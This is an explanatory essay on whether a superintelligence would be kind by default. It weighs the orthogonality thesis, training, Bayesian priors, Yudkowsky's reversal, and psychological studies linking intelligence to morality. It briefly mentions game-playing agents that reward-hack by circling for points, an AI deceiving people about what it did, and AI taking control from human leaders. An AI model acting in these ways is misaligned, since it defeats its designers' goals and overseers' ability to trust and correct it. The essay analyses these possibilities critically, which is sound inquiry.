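# Does greater intelligence bring benevolence? The case for and against expecting a kind superintelligence by default

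## What does it mean to expect a superintelligence to be kind by default?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it excelled only at chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because no one can have a conversation with it.

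Some people expect a superintelligence to be kind. Their simplest argument is that smarter people seem to be kinder, so a superintelligence, which would be far smarter than any person, should be kinder still. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) rejects the strongest version of this view but sees some merit in the intuition. Other things being equal, a smarter person should reason better, learn faster and know more, and it would be odd if moral reasoning and moral knowledge were exceptions.

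People expect a superintelligence to be kind by default for three reasons. Among individuals, intelligence and decent behaviour seem to go together. Civilisations seem to have become more humane as they learned more. And some people think careful reasoning leads towards moral truth, so a mind that reasons better than any of us should reach it too.

### Intelligence, goals and kindness

For people, intelligence means what tests of reasoning measure. The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern test in 1905, using thirty short tasks such as counting coins and remembering digits. Testers now scale scores to an average of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, so an IQ score shows how a person ranks among other people. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that such a ranking suits machines poorly, since some might outperform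 others by many orders of magnitude and each advance in technology would shift the whole distribution.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", without specifying the goals. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the tester sets the goal through rewards, much as an experimenter uses food to show a rat what to do. Two agents could therefore be equally intelligent and have opposite goals. The plain inference from intelligence to kindness changes the meaning of "intelligence" along the way, from scoring well on tests, as smart people do, to being very good at achieving one's goals, as a superintelligence would be.

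A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. People pursue most things in a day, such as money or a seat on the train, as a means to something else. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2013) uses a rough behavioural test for machines: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

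Benevolence is caring about the welfare of others for its own sake and acting on that care. This follows the stricter sense of altruism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, which requires a desire to benefit someone for that person's sake. A shopkeeper who is pleasant because it helps sales is behaving well but may not be benevolent. Customers will find it hard to tell the difference until being pleasant stops helping sales.

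Moral competence, which is knowing what moral norms require and being able to predict and explain moral judgments, also differs from moral motivation, which is being moved to act as morality requires. In most people the two occur together, which is why philosophers are so interested in the "amoralist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the amoralist as an apparently rational person who seems to make moral judgments and remains indifferent to them.

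Psychopathic offenders may be a real case of people who understand morality but aren't moved by it. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. All three groups thought it worse to harm someone by physical contact than at a distance, even where the harm would save more lives, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they approved of the harm. Yet the psychopathic men's crimes included murder and sexual offences. This evidence is only suggestive, because a study with 14 psychopathic men can easily miss a real difference, and earlier researchers had found that psychopaths have trouble telling a moral wrong from a breach of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. *Rational, emotional, or both?*,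 a later article on psychopathy, offers the idea that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care as only one possible explanation of the mixed findings.

AI systems already have a good deal of moral competence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had leading language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, list what a good analysis of a moral case should consider. The models' lists covered 83 to 89% of the considerations on lists written by people, and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant considerations. These results measure moral knowledge, which a system could have without caring about anyone. Bostrom made the same distinction in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but that its original motivations would be up to its designers.

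(Some recent work on AI uses "moral competence" for something more demanding. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) it means producing acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons, as opposed to merely producing them.)

### Three strengths of the claim

"Intelligence brings benevolence" can mean at least three things.

- **The guarantee.** No mind could be superintelligent without being benevolent.
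- **The general tendency.** Intelligence makes benevolence likely in any mind, whatever it consists of and however it came about.
- **The human tendency.** Intelligence makes benevolence likely in minds that come about as ours do, through evolution and then an upbringing among other people.

The guarantee is false if even one cruel superintelligence is possible. The tendencies allow for exceptions, so a brilliant war criminal no more disproves them than a ninety-year-old lifelong smoker disproves the link between smoking and cancer. Dung discusses one serious defender of the general tendency, the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove the moral part without damaging the rest.

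Studies of people bear most directly on the version of the claim that says smarter people tend to be kinder, but this version is also the least informative about a superintelligence. To apply it, someone would first have to show that a superintelligence resembles humans in whatever way makes smart people kind.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known reply to this line of thought is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." This means that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. His examples include a mind that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of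 Boracay and one that wants as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom allowed for some exceptions to the thesis. A very dim system might not have the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong called the thesis false if taken literally. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to work with, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. With those exclusions, his version is that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

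He defended the thesis by asking what denying it would involve. If progress toward a goal can be measured, it can be rewarded, and an agent that is good at collecting reward will then pursue the goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to hold, for some goal, two things that are hard to believe. The first is that no pattern of rewards would ever train a capable agent to pursue it, and the second is that a human society that badly wanted such an agent would fail to build one even with a million years and huge resources. If the thesis is true, the guarantee is false, so those who want to keep the guarantee must find something in intelligence itself that rules out bad goals.

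Armstrong and Bostrom were both writing about which kinds of mind can exist. Bostrom added in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one likes. The thesis doesn't settle how likely a superintelligence is to be kind. It could be true even if ninety-nine superintelligences out of a hundred turned out kind, just as a very tall person can weigh very little even though height is a decent guide to weight. Dung, who defends the thesis, concedes that "very likely moral" is strictly compatible with it, though he thinks this goes against its spirit. He responds to the claim that a superintelligence would very likely be moral by distinguishing competence from motivation, arguing that a mind that wants only paperclips could know all of ethics and have no motive to act on it, nor any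 obvious reason to trade its goal for a better one.

Critics often attack a stronger thesis than the one Bostrom stated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes an "absolute separation" of intelligence from values. It argues that the two are intertwined in evolved creatures, since an animal's needs guide what it learns about the world. That may well be right about organisms. If it is, it supports the case for a tendency in humans, but a paperclip-maker is still possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson chooses a better target when he rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis, because that version is about likelihood.

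The thesis also isn't evidence that a superintelligence will probably be dangerous. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) writes that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals. Together with other premises, he argues, this suggests that before releasing a very capable agent, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. Armstrong saw the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that they would have to work at giving an AI good goals.

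In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong also predicted that the thesis would matter less with time. While nobody knew how engineers would build advanced AI, almost any goal seemed possible. As the methods became clear, the range of possible goals would narrow. Shortly before the first such systems were built, the likely outcome would be either the goals the designers wanted or a specific kind of failure to instill them. Much about the methods is now clear, and the most important is training.

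### Training and upbringing

Training is an optimisation process that adjusts an AI system until it scores well on some measure. A language model begins as a huge collection of more or less random numbers. Engineers have it predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, and after each batch of guesses an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the next guesses slightly better. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, people or other programs score the model's answers, and the procedure changes the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more frequent. The model's dispositions, helpful or otherwise, result from this process. Dung sees in reinforcement learning a working analogue of the orthogonality thesis, because engineers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points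 and ignoring the game. Dung leaves open whether the very broad abilities of a superintelligence could also come from just any reward.

Parents build on wants a child already has, such as hunger, fear, a need for company and a liking for approval. Bostrom observes that members of an intelligent social species might be expected to feel loyalty to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputation, but an artificial mind need not have any of these traits. Its motives are also harder to infer. A model that cares about its users and one that cares only about high scores could give identical answers throughout training, and so get the same scores. Parents can't look inside a child's head either, but they can draw on the child's similarity to themselves. On the other hand, language models learn from human writing, which is full of concern for other people. It is hard to say how much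 of that concern survives as a goal rather than as knowledge of how people talk.

### Why the choice of default matters

The practical disagreement is over what probability to start from. *Bayesianism II* (Easwaran, 2011) uses the standard terms "prior" for the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence and "posterior" for the probability afterwards. A default prior is the one people start from unless someone argues them out of it.

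Priors usually come from a reference class, a set of similar cases. An insurer, for example, prices a new driver's policy by looking at other drivers of the same age. People disagree about which class to use for a superintelligence. Candidates include very intelligent people, recent AI systems, and the whole range of possible minds. Bostrom suggests that all human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster within that range. His example is the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but had nearly identical brains. Using clever humans as the reference class assumes that a superintelligence would be similar to them.

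If kindness is the default, the burden of proof falls on people who worry about a superintelligence. They must show what would go wrong, and until they do, everyone else may assume it will be kind. Armstrong wrote his draft to shift that burden, and he said in an opening note that it would succeed if it forced people who expect kindness to offer positive arguments instead of assuming it. Giving up this default does not mean assuming hostility, and anyone who thinks a superintelligence will probably be dangerous must argue for that too.

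The default also fixes how much evidence is enough. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a given superintelligence is benevolent and *E* some observation of how it behaves. Bayes' rule then gives

P(*H* | *E*) / P(not-*H* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not-*H*)] × [P(*H*) / P(not-*H*)]

The odds that a mind is benevolent after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the observation is if the mind is benevolent than if it is not. Suppose two people each want to be 99% sure that a superintelligence is benevolent before they give it control of anything important. One starts at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, and needs evidence that is 11 times likelier if the superintelligence is benevolent. The other starts at 10% and needs evidence that is 891 times likelier. The same run of good behaviour could satisfy the first person and leave the second far from convinced,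 even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that a successful prediction should raise confidence in a hypothesis more when the result is more surprising. Courtesy is unsurprising from a system that engineers have trained to be courteous. If a benevolent mind and an indifferent one would be equally polite, the likelihood ratio is one, and neither person's confidence should change.

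## Who has held this expectation, and why does it come so easily?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known people warning that a superintelligence could kill everyone, was sure in the late 1990s that one would be good. He came to this view as a teenager and described it, with some embarrassment, in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008.

### Yudkowsky's belief and its reversal

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls that his parents told him experience mattered more than intelligence, for example when he questioned their religion. He decided that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines smarter than people build machines that are smarter still, and knew at once that he would spend his life trying to bring one about.

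Someone then asked Yudkowsky how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, arguing that being a good person takes wisdom, not intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this was denial. He reasoned that he had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking hard, and that less intelligent animals can't grasp some moral ideas. His example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, which nobody can explain to a chimpanzee. In this puzzle, each of two people gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. He thought superintelligence would surely bring "supermorality".

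The chimpanzee example shows that some moral thinking requires intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough. Someone who understands the Prisoner's Dilemma can use that understanding to cooperate or to cheat more cleverly. Yudkowsky's own case has the same weakness. As a boy he already believed that the strong should serve the weak, so he couldn't tell from his own experience what intelligence would do for someone with bad intentions.

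By 1997 he wanted a proof that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reconstructs it from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the same website. The proof relies on expected value, which is the average of an action's possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, and let *V* be the value of an action if it does. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same, say zero. For any two actions *A* and *B*, the difference in expected value is then

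*p* × [*V*(*A*) − *V*(*B*)] + (1 − *p*) × [0 − 0]

The second term is always zero, so the possibility that nothing matters can't affect the choice, and we may as well act as if life has meaning. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to agree on what that meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for humans, and we need a superintelligence to solve it. Yudkowsky also answered the fear that the machine would wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity would be right, or nothing is right, in which case building the machine can't be wrong.

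The arithmetic is correct, and as Yudkowsky later noticed, it works just as well if every outcome is worth 100. But the argument leaves out the case in which some things do matter and the superintelligence doesn't care about them. Yudkowsky missed this case because he thought of "should" as a force that would bind any mind that worked out what it should do. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, also on Read the Sequences, he says the flaw was equating a "universally compelling argument" with "right". There may be no argument that would persuade every possible mind, and if there is one, it may not lead to anything people would call right.

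Yudkowsky was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and he thinks he would have found the flaw in this one if he had wanted to. But he accepted beliefs he liked as long as the evidence allowed them, and demanded conclusive evidence only for beliefs he disliked. The belief that a superintelligence would be kind is very appealing, because a kind superintelligence would solve nearly every other problem.

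Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. By 2001 he was recommending that engineers design AI to be friendly, but only as a precaution. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) places the real break some time after 2002, while he was trying to write a science-fiction story. The plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen, along with whatever earlier events would lead to it. The effect had no mind or desires, but it pushed the future into a narrow range of possibilities, as do human intelligence and natural selection, which he had until then thought of as opposites. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

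People readily imagine that a very wise mind would reconsider a stupid goal, but less so when they think of the mind as a physical process that just makes things happen. Yudkowsky came to see the goal as a separate part of the machine, which a builder could replace to make the machine steer the future somewhere else. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

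A commenter named Roko objected that not all minds are optimization processes of this kind, and Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't fit the mathematical ideal. His reversal therefore counts against a guarantee of kindness, but it leaves open how likely kindness is in the minds engineers build.

### Peaceful aliens

Some astronomers have made a similar assumption about life on other planets. In *Shouting At the Cosmos*, the astronomer and science-fiction writer David Brin criticises a plan to beam powerful radio messages at the stars without consulting anyone outside a small group of enthusiasts. Brin reports that radio astronomers in Russia almost unanimously supported the plan because they assumed that every advanced civilisation must be altruistic. He traces this assumption to a 1930s Soviet doctrine, which he attributes to the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, that advanced civilisations would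 be altruistic and socialist. Brin was involved in the dispute, and the Russians might not accept his account of their reasons.

A more common argument is that any civilisation that has lasted long enough for us to hear from it must be peaceful, because it would have destroyed itself if it hadn't given up war. The science writer Keith Cooper explains this argument in Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He can see its appeal but thinks the logic is faulty, because a civilisation could stop fighting itself and still be ruthless with outsiders. The argument would also be of little use for a newly built superintelligence, since no long history would have weeded out the violent ones.

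The economist Robin Hanson prefers to look at what has happened when cultures or species met on Earth. In a comment in the Foresight Institute's *Alien Invasion*, he calls that record "not especially encouraging" and thinks people trust theories about peaceful aliens far too easily. The dispute is over which reference class to use, and Hanson's has its own problem, because none of the conquerors in it was nearly as advanced as the civilisations the astronomers have in mind.

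Brin has also asked what morals intelligent bears would have, given that male bears often kill cubs. Such bears might preach restraint or write great literature about the beauty of the custom, and more intelligence would help them do either.

Someone can think kindness is likely and still consider it too risky to rely on. The astronomer Carl Sagan believed in altruistic aliens, but according to Brin he still called sending messages deeply unwise and thought newcomers to the cosmos should listen quietly for a long time first.

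### Gawdat and Musk

Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, is one of the more outspoken optimists. He expects things to get worse first, as the title of his August 2025 interview on The Diary of a CEO, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!*, suggests. According to Fortune (2025), he believes life will improve only once AI takes over from "the evil people at the top". He thinks leaders will have to hand over to AI, because those who refuse will lose their advantage.

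In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Gawdat called intelligence "not inherently good or inherently bad" and said that the result depends on what people use it for. He expects a race for AI supremacy that serves only a few people to bring a short dystopia, with a turning point 12 to 15 years away and abundance after that. He blames the people directing the machines. But removing them helps only if an AI that answers to nobody would be kinder than they were, which again assumes that AI will be kind by default.

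Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, puts more weight on curiosity. In July 2025, he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). He explained why in *Elon Musk*, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode of 5 February 2026. Aaronson's optimism draws on what education does for people, whereas Musk starts from xAI's mission to understand the universe. He argues that a mind with that mission has to exist and be curious, so it would want intelligence to spread and last. It would also want to see what becomes of humanity, because people are more interesting than rocks. If it killed everyone, it would gain a few more identical robots but lose all the information that humanity had yet to produce. Musk adds that the AI must be rigorous about truth, since a rocket with a design error blows up whatever its makers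 believe. He also says that forcing an AI to lie could drive it insane.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that humans want to understand the universe too, and they haven't spread chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that we have at least set up protected zones for chimpanzees when we could have exterminated them. Patel asked whether this was the best that humans could hope for. He also pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were good at finding the truth about physics. Musk replied that people who are stuck in a system will do their physics within it, which doesn't mean they believe in it. That may clear some of the physicists, but it also implies that their respect for the truth didn't stop them from working for terrible governments.

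Patel's best objection was that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk called reality the best verifier, then agreed that engineers also need tools to look inside an AI and see where it tried to deceive them. He also said, "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties." He doesn't expect humans to stay in control of anything vastly smarter than they are, so he wants to give AI good values while that is still possible.

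Musk's argument is therefore about a particular goal, which engineers would have to give the AI, and it provides no reason to expect benevolence even if they succeed. A beetle collector finds beetles fascinating but still kills and pins them. An AI that preserved humanity out of curiosity might want people to have interesting lives, which aren't always good.

### Tom and OmegaAI

People with no theory about aliens or curiosity make the same leap. The psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mainly in Britain. (Preregistered means that they recorded their plans before collecting the data.)

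Participants read about either a man, Tom, or an AI, OmegaAI. In some studies, they learned that experts had rated the character's intelligence as extremely high or very low, and they had to assume the experts were right. In others, the character began with very low intelligence and then became superhumanly intelligent, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. Participants rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the character to be, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. The second design is more revealing because only the character's intelligence changes.

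Participants expected the more intelligent versions of Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral. They might have meant only that a smart machine would know more about morality, which is reasonable, so the later studies separated moral competence from moral motivation. For competence, participants judged how well Tom or OmegaAI knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could explain why an action was right or wrong. For motivation, they judged how much Tom or OmegaAI wanted to avoid harm, help others and be fair. Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. This definition is close to Legg and Hutter's and does not imply kindness.

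It made little difference. Participants expected competence to rise the most, but they expected motivation to rise too. In one study, participants rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after the breakthrough, and in another they estimated the change directly. The table gives the effects as *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation of participants' answers about that change.

| Effect of higher intelligence on perceived… | OmegaAI, before and after | Tom, before and after | OmegaAI, asked directly | Tom, asked directly |
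|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

These are large effects for motivation. If the changes followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.07 would mean that about 86% of participants thought better of OmegaAI's motives after the breakthrough, and 0.56 would mean about 71% for Tom. The evidence for a gap between Tom and OmegaAI is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The gap nearly disappeared when participants answered directly, and a study in which each person read only one description found no such gap for motivation. Part of the gap may arise because participants in that study thought worse of the AI's motives overall, which left more room for improvement.

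Higher intelligence didn't reliably make OmegaAI seem less dangerous. The small fall in perceived danger in the before-and-after study is weak evidence because its Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio for an effect against no effect, was 0.98, so the data hardly favoured either. When participants answered directly, they expected a smarter OmegaAI to be both more dangerous and more trustworthy. These expectations are compatible, since a surgeon with better intentions and a sharper knife is more trustworthy but could also do more damage. Myers and Everett suggest that belief in the AI's good motives may reduce the fear that its abilities would otherwise cause.

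The source of the inference is less clear. One candidate is the halo effect, in which learning one good thing about someone makes people think well of them in general. Myers and Everett doubt that a simple halo effect fully explains the results, because making the character more moral raised perceived intelligence more than making the character more intelligent raised perceived morality. Participants may also have believed that intelligence and morality go together in people and assumed the same of OmegaAI, though this doesn't explain why some of the effects were larger for the AI. Myers and Everett suggest that people see decency as natural in humans, even unintelligent ones, but think a machine would have to work it out. Or participants may have assumed that any company able to make such a breakthrough would also make its AI behave well. That would be a belief about companies, and the descriptions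 don't entirely rule it out, even though they mentioned only a gain in intelligence.

People don't automatically make this inference for every kind of intelligence. Myers and Everett mention earlier research in which people associated superhuman abilities from brain enhancement with immorality. Their own participants were mostly British and judged short descriptions, so people elsewhere, or people who had used OmegaAI, might answer differently.

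Still, participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except how intelligent it was, so their belief in its good motives must have come mostly from what they already assumed about intelligence, machines or the people who make them. This weakens one argument for expecting kindness by default, that so many people naturally expect it. If they all rely on the same habit of thought, their agreement is little better as evidence than one person's opinion.

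The experiments can't show that the expectation is false, because they measured beliefs about an imaginary machine, not the behaviour of a real one. People can reach a true conclusion out of habit. Myers and Everett accept that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. They also accept that more capable AI systems now tend to match human moral judgements better, which they put down largely to safety training. Fear of AI could also be a habit, perhaps picked up from films. Participants' habit of linking intelligence with kindness reflects something true, at least about people, if the cleverer people they had met really were kinder.

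## Are smarter people kinder?

No test measures benevolence directly, so researchers studying whether smarter people are kinder have used criminal records, personality questionnaires, charitable donations and small sums of money handed out in laboratories. Their findings depend a good deal on which measure they use.

Studies of intelligence and kindness usually report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two traits go together. At a correlation of 0.10, people who are one standard deviation more intelligent are on average a tenth of a standard deviation kinder. If both traits follow a bell curve, the smarter of two people picked at random will also be the kinder one 50% of the time at a correlation of zero, 53% at 0.10 and 60% at 0.30.

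### Criminal records

The clearest differences are in crime. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) compared the test scores of 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987 with nine measures of offending from official records. As conscripts, the men had taken tests of verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning, each scored from 1 to 9. The psychologist James Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, quotes the study's finding that by age 21, men in the three lowest score categories were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction as men in the three highest. The gap was about as large for other kinds of offence, and it was similar on all three tests.

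Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose, except at the extremes. Men in the lowest category offended slightly less than those just above them, perhaps, Thompson suggests, because carers supervised some of them. At the top, the decline levelled off and may even have reversed a little. If the nine-point scale follows the usual convention, its highest category holds about 4% of the men, roughly those with an IQ above 126. That would be about 860 men with few convictions among them, so the small rise could easily be chance. Still, the Finnish records give no sign that crime continues to fall among the very clever.

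Official records miss unsolved crimes, and clever offenders may be better at getting away with theirs. An anonymous commenter on Thompson's article claimed a high IQ and several run-ins with the police but no convictions, thanks to fast talking and an expensive lawyer. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams accepts that more intelligent criminals seem to evade arrest more often but doesn't think this explains the whole pattern. The Finnish records also stop at age 21, before most people have had the chance to commit fraud at work, and leave out men who never did military service.

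Even a complete record of every crime would be a poor measure of kindness. Most people at every level of intelligence are never convicted of a felony, and someone can obey the law because they care about others, fear prison or have nothing to gain from breaking it.

### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists measure something closer to kindness by asking people about themselves. Agreeableness, which concerns getting along with others, is one of the "Big Five", the broad traits many of them use to describe personality. They often divide it into compassion, which is feeling for other people, and politeness, which is respecting their wishes and observing good manners.

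Two teams have pooled the research on how these traits relate to intelligence. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combines 272 studies of 162,636 people, and *Personality-Intelligence Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) draws on an even larger collection. The table gives correlations with general intelligence, before any correction for measurement error. The two collections probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

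| Trait | Correlation | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | 109,984 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | 329,621 | Stanek and Ones |
| Compassion | 0.21 | 357,568 | Stanek and Ones |
| Compassion (Big Five Aspect Scales) | 0.10 | 3,044 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Compassion (Big Five Inventory–2) | 0.01 | 1,477 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Politeness | 0.00 | 7,747 | Stanek and Ones |
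| Politeness | 0.03 | 3,044 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Altruism | −0.07 | 28,635 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Honesty–humility | 0.02 | 32,165 | Anglim and colleagues |

Nearly all of these numbers are close to zero. The exception is Stanek and Ones's figure for compassion, which rises to 0.26 once they correct for measurement error. With a correlation of that size, the smarter of two people would be the more compassionate one about 58% of the time.

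But more than 99% of the people behind that figure took part in one survey, Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960. Stanek and Ones also published *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, which puts the correlation between intelligence and compassion at −0.01, based on 16 samples totaling 3,021 people. The uncertainty range for this estimate is about −0.08 to 0.06, well below 0.26.

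The Project Talent survey shouldn't simply be discarded, because it was large and representative and the 16 other samples were neither. But Stanek and Ones say in *Of Anchors & Sails* that for another trait where Project Talent supplies most of the data, it is hard to know whether other studies would find the same. The compassion results give a further reason for caution. In data that come almost entirely from Project Talent, compassion correlates 0.32 with verbal ability and only 0.03 with the ability to picture shapes in the mind. If compassion went with intelligence in general, it should correlate with both. Perhaps the students who read well could better tell which answers sounded nice. Girls may also have scored higher than boys on both the verbal tests and the compassion questions.

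Politeness shows no link with general intelligence, but it has a slightly negative link with some specific abilities. *Of Anchors & Sails* reports correlations of −0.12 for spotting patterns and −0.16 for reasoning with numbers. Stanek and Ones wonder whether able people need good manners less to get what they want.

Personality questionnaires can pick up some links with intelligence, so crude measurement alone doesn't explain the near-zero results. Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and openness to experience, and 0.25 for the part of openness that concerns interest in ideas. They also looked for curved relationships, in which a trait might rise or fall only among the most intelligent, and found very little evidence of them.

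All of this evidence relies on people's descriptions of themselves. Clever people might know which answers are flattering and give those, or they might judge their own conduct more harshly than other people judge theirs. The first error would raise the correlation and the second would lower it, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

### Psychopathy

If intelligence made people care about others, psychopaths should be rare among intelligent people. Psychopathy is a group of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, deceitfulness and impulsiveness. Films tend to portray psychopaths as brilliant, like Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*, and one of the first doctors to describe the condition listed "good intelligence" among its features.

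*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) combined 105 correlations between intelligence and psychopathy, from 27,094 people, and found an average of −0.07. More intelligent people are, on average, very slightly less psychopathic. This is evidence against the stereotype of the brilliant psychopath, but only weak support for the idea that smarter people are kinder.

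The average also combines two different results. Researchers commonly split psychopathy into a cold, manipulative side and an impulsive, rule-breaking side. The impulsive side had a correlation of −0.09 with intelligence, while the correlation for the cold side was almost zero (0.005). For the cold side, the correlation was slightly positive among men (0.05) and clearly negative among women (−0.17). Antisocial personality disorder, which doctors diagnose largely from behaviour, had a correlation of −0.13 with intelligence.

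Intelligent people have less of the part of psychopathy that gets people into trouble. Emotional coldness is closer to the opposite of benevolence, and its average link with intelligence hides a difference between men and women that nobody has fully explained. The studies' results also varied by more than chance would explain. Some studies recruited in prisons, so they would have missed intelligent psychopaths who had stayed out of prison.

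### Giving money away

Economists try to avoid relying on people's descriptions of themselves by watching what they do with real money. In the simplest experiment, called the dictator game, the experimenter gives one person some money and lets them decide how much to share with a stranger. The stranger has no say and usually never learns who the giver was. The giver has nothing to gain by sharing, so generosity in this game looks more like benevolence than generosity between people who will meet again does.

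The findings conflict. Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2013), in *Too smart to be selfish?*, gave students two versions of this kind of task. Students with higher mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were more generous in both, although students with higher grades were more selfish in one. The psychologist Hermann Brandstätter and the economist Werner Güth (2002), in *Personality in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found no relationship between intelligence and generosity. The economists Avner Ben-Ner, Fanmin Kong and Louis Putterman (2004), in *Share and Share Alike?*, found that people who did better on a short intelligence test tended to give less.

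Experiments like these could easily miss a weak link between intelligence and generosity. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and behaviour in six economic games, and none of the traits they examined had an average correlation above 0.26 with generous or cooperative choices. Suppose intelligence affected generosity only through compassion, with a correlation of 0.10 between intelligence and compassion and 0.26 between compassion and giving. The correlation between intelligence and giving would then be about 0.03 (0.10 × 0.26), and detecting it would take several thousand participants.

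Asking people about their everyday behavior doesn't settle the matter either. In *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019) gave 518 Chinese undergraduates a test of abstract reasoning and asked how often they helped others. Students who scored higher reported helping more. They also reported more empathy and said being a moral person mattered more to them. Those traits could explain the link, or some students may have given flattering answers to every question.

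Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to charitable behavior?*, found little or no link between the two. They asked 662 people how much money they had given to charity in the past year and how many hours they had volunteered in the past three months. The correlation with IQ was 0.01 for money and −0.06 for volunteering, and adjusting for income made no difference. With that many people, the true correlation for money probably lies between −0.07 and 0.09, so the survey rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

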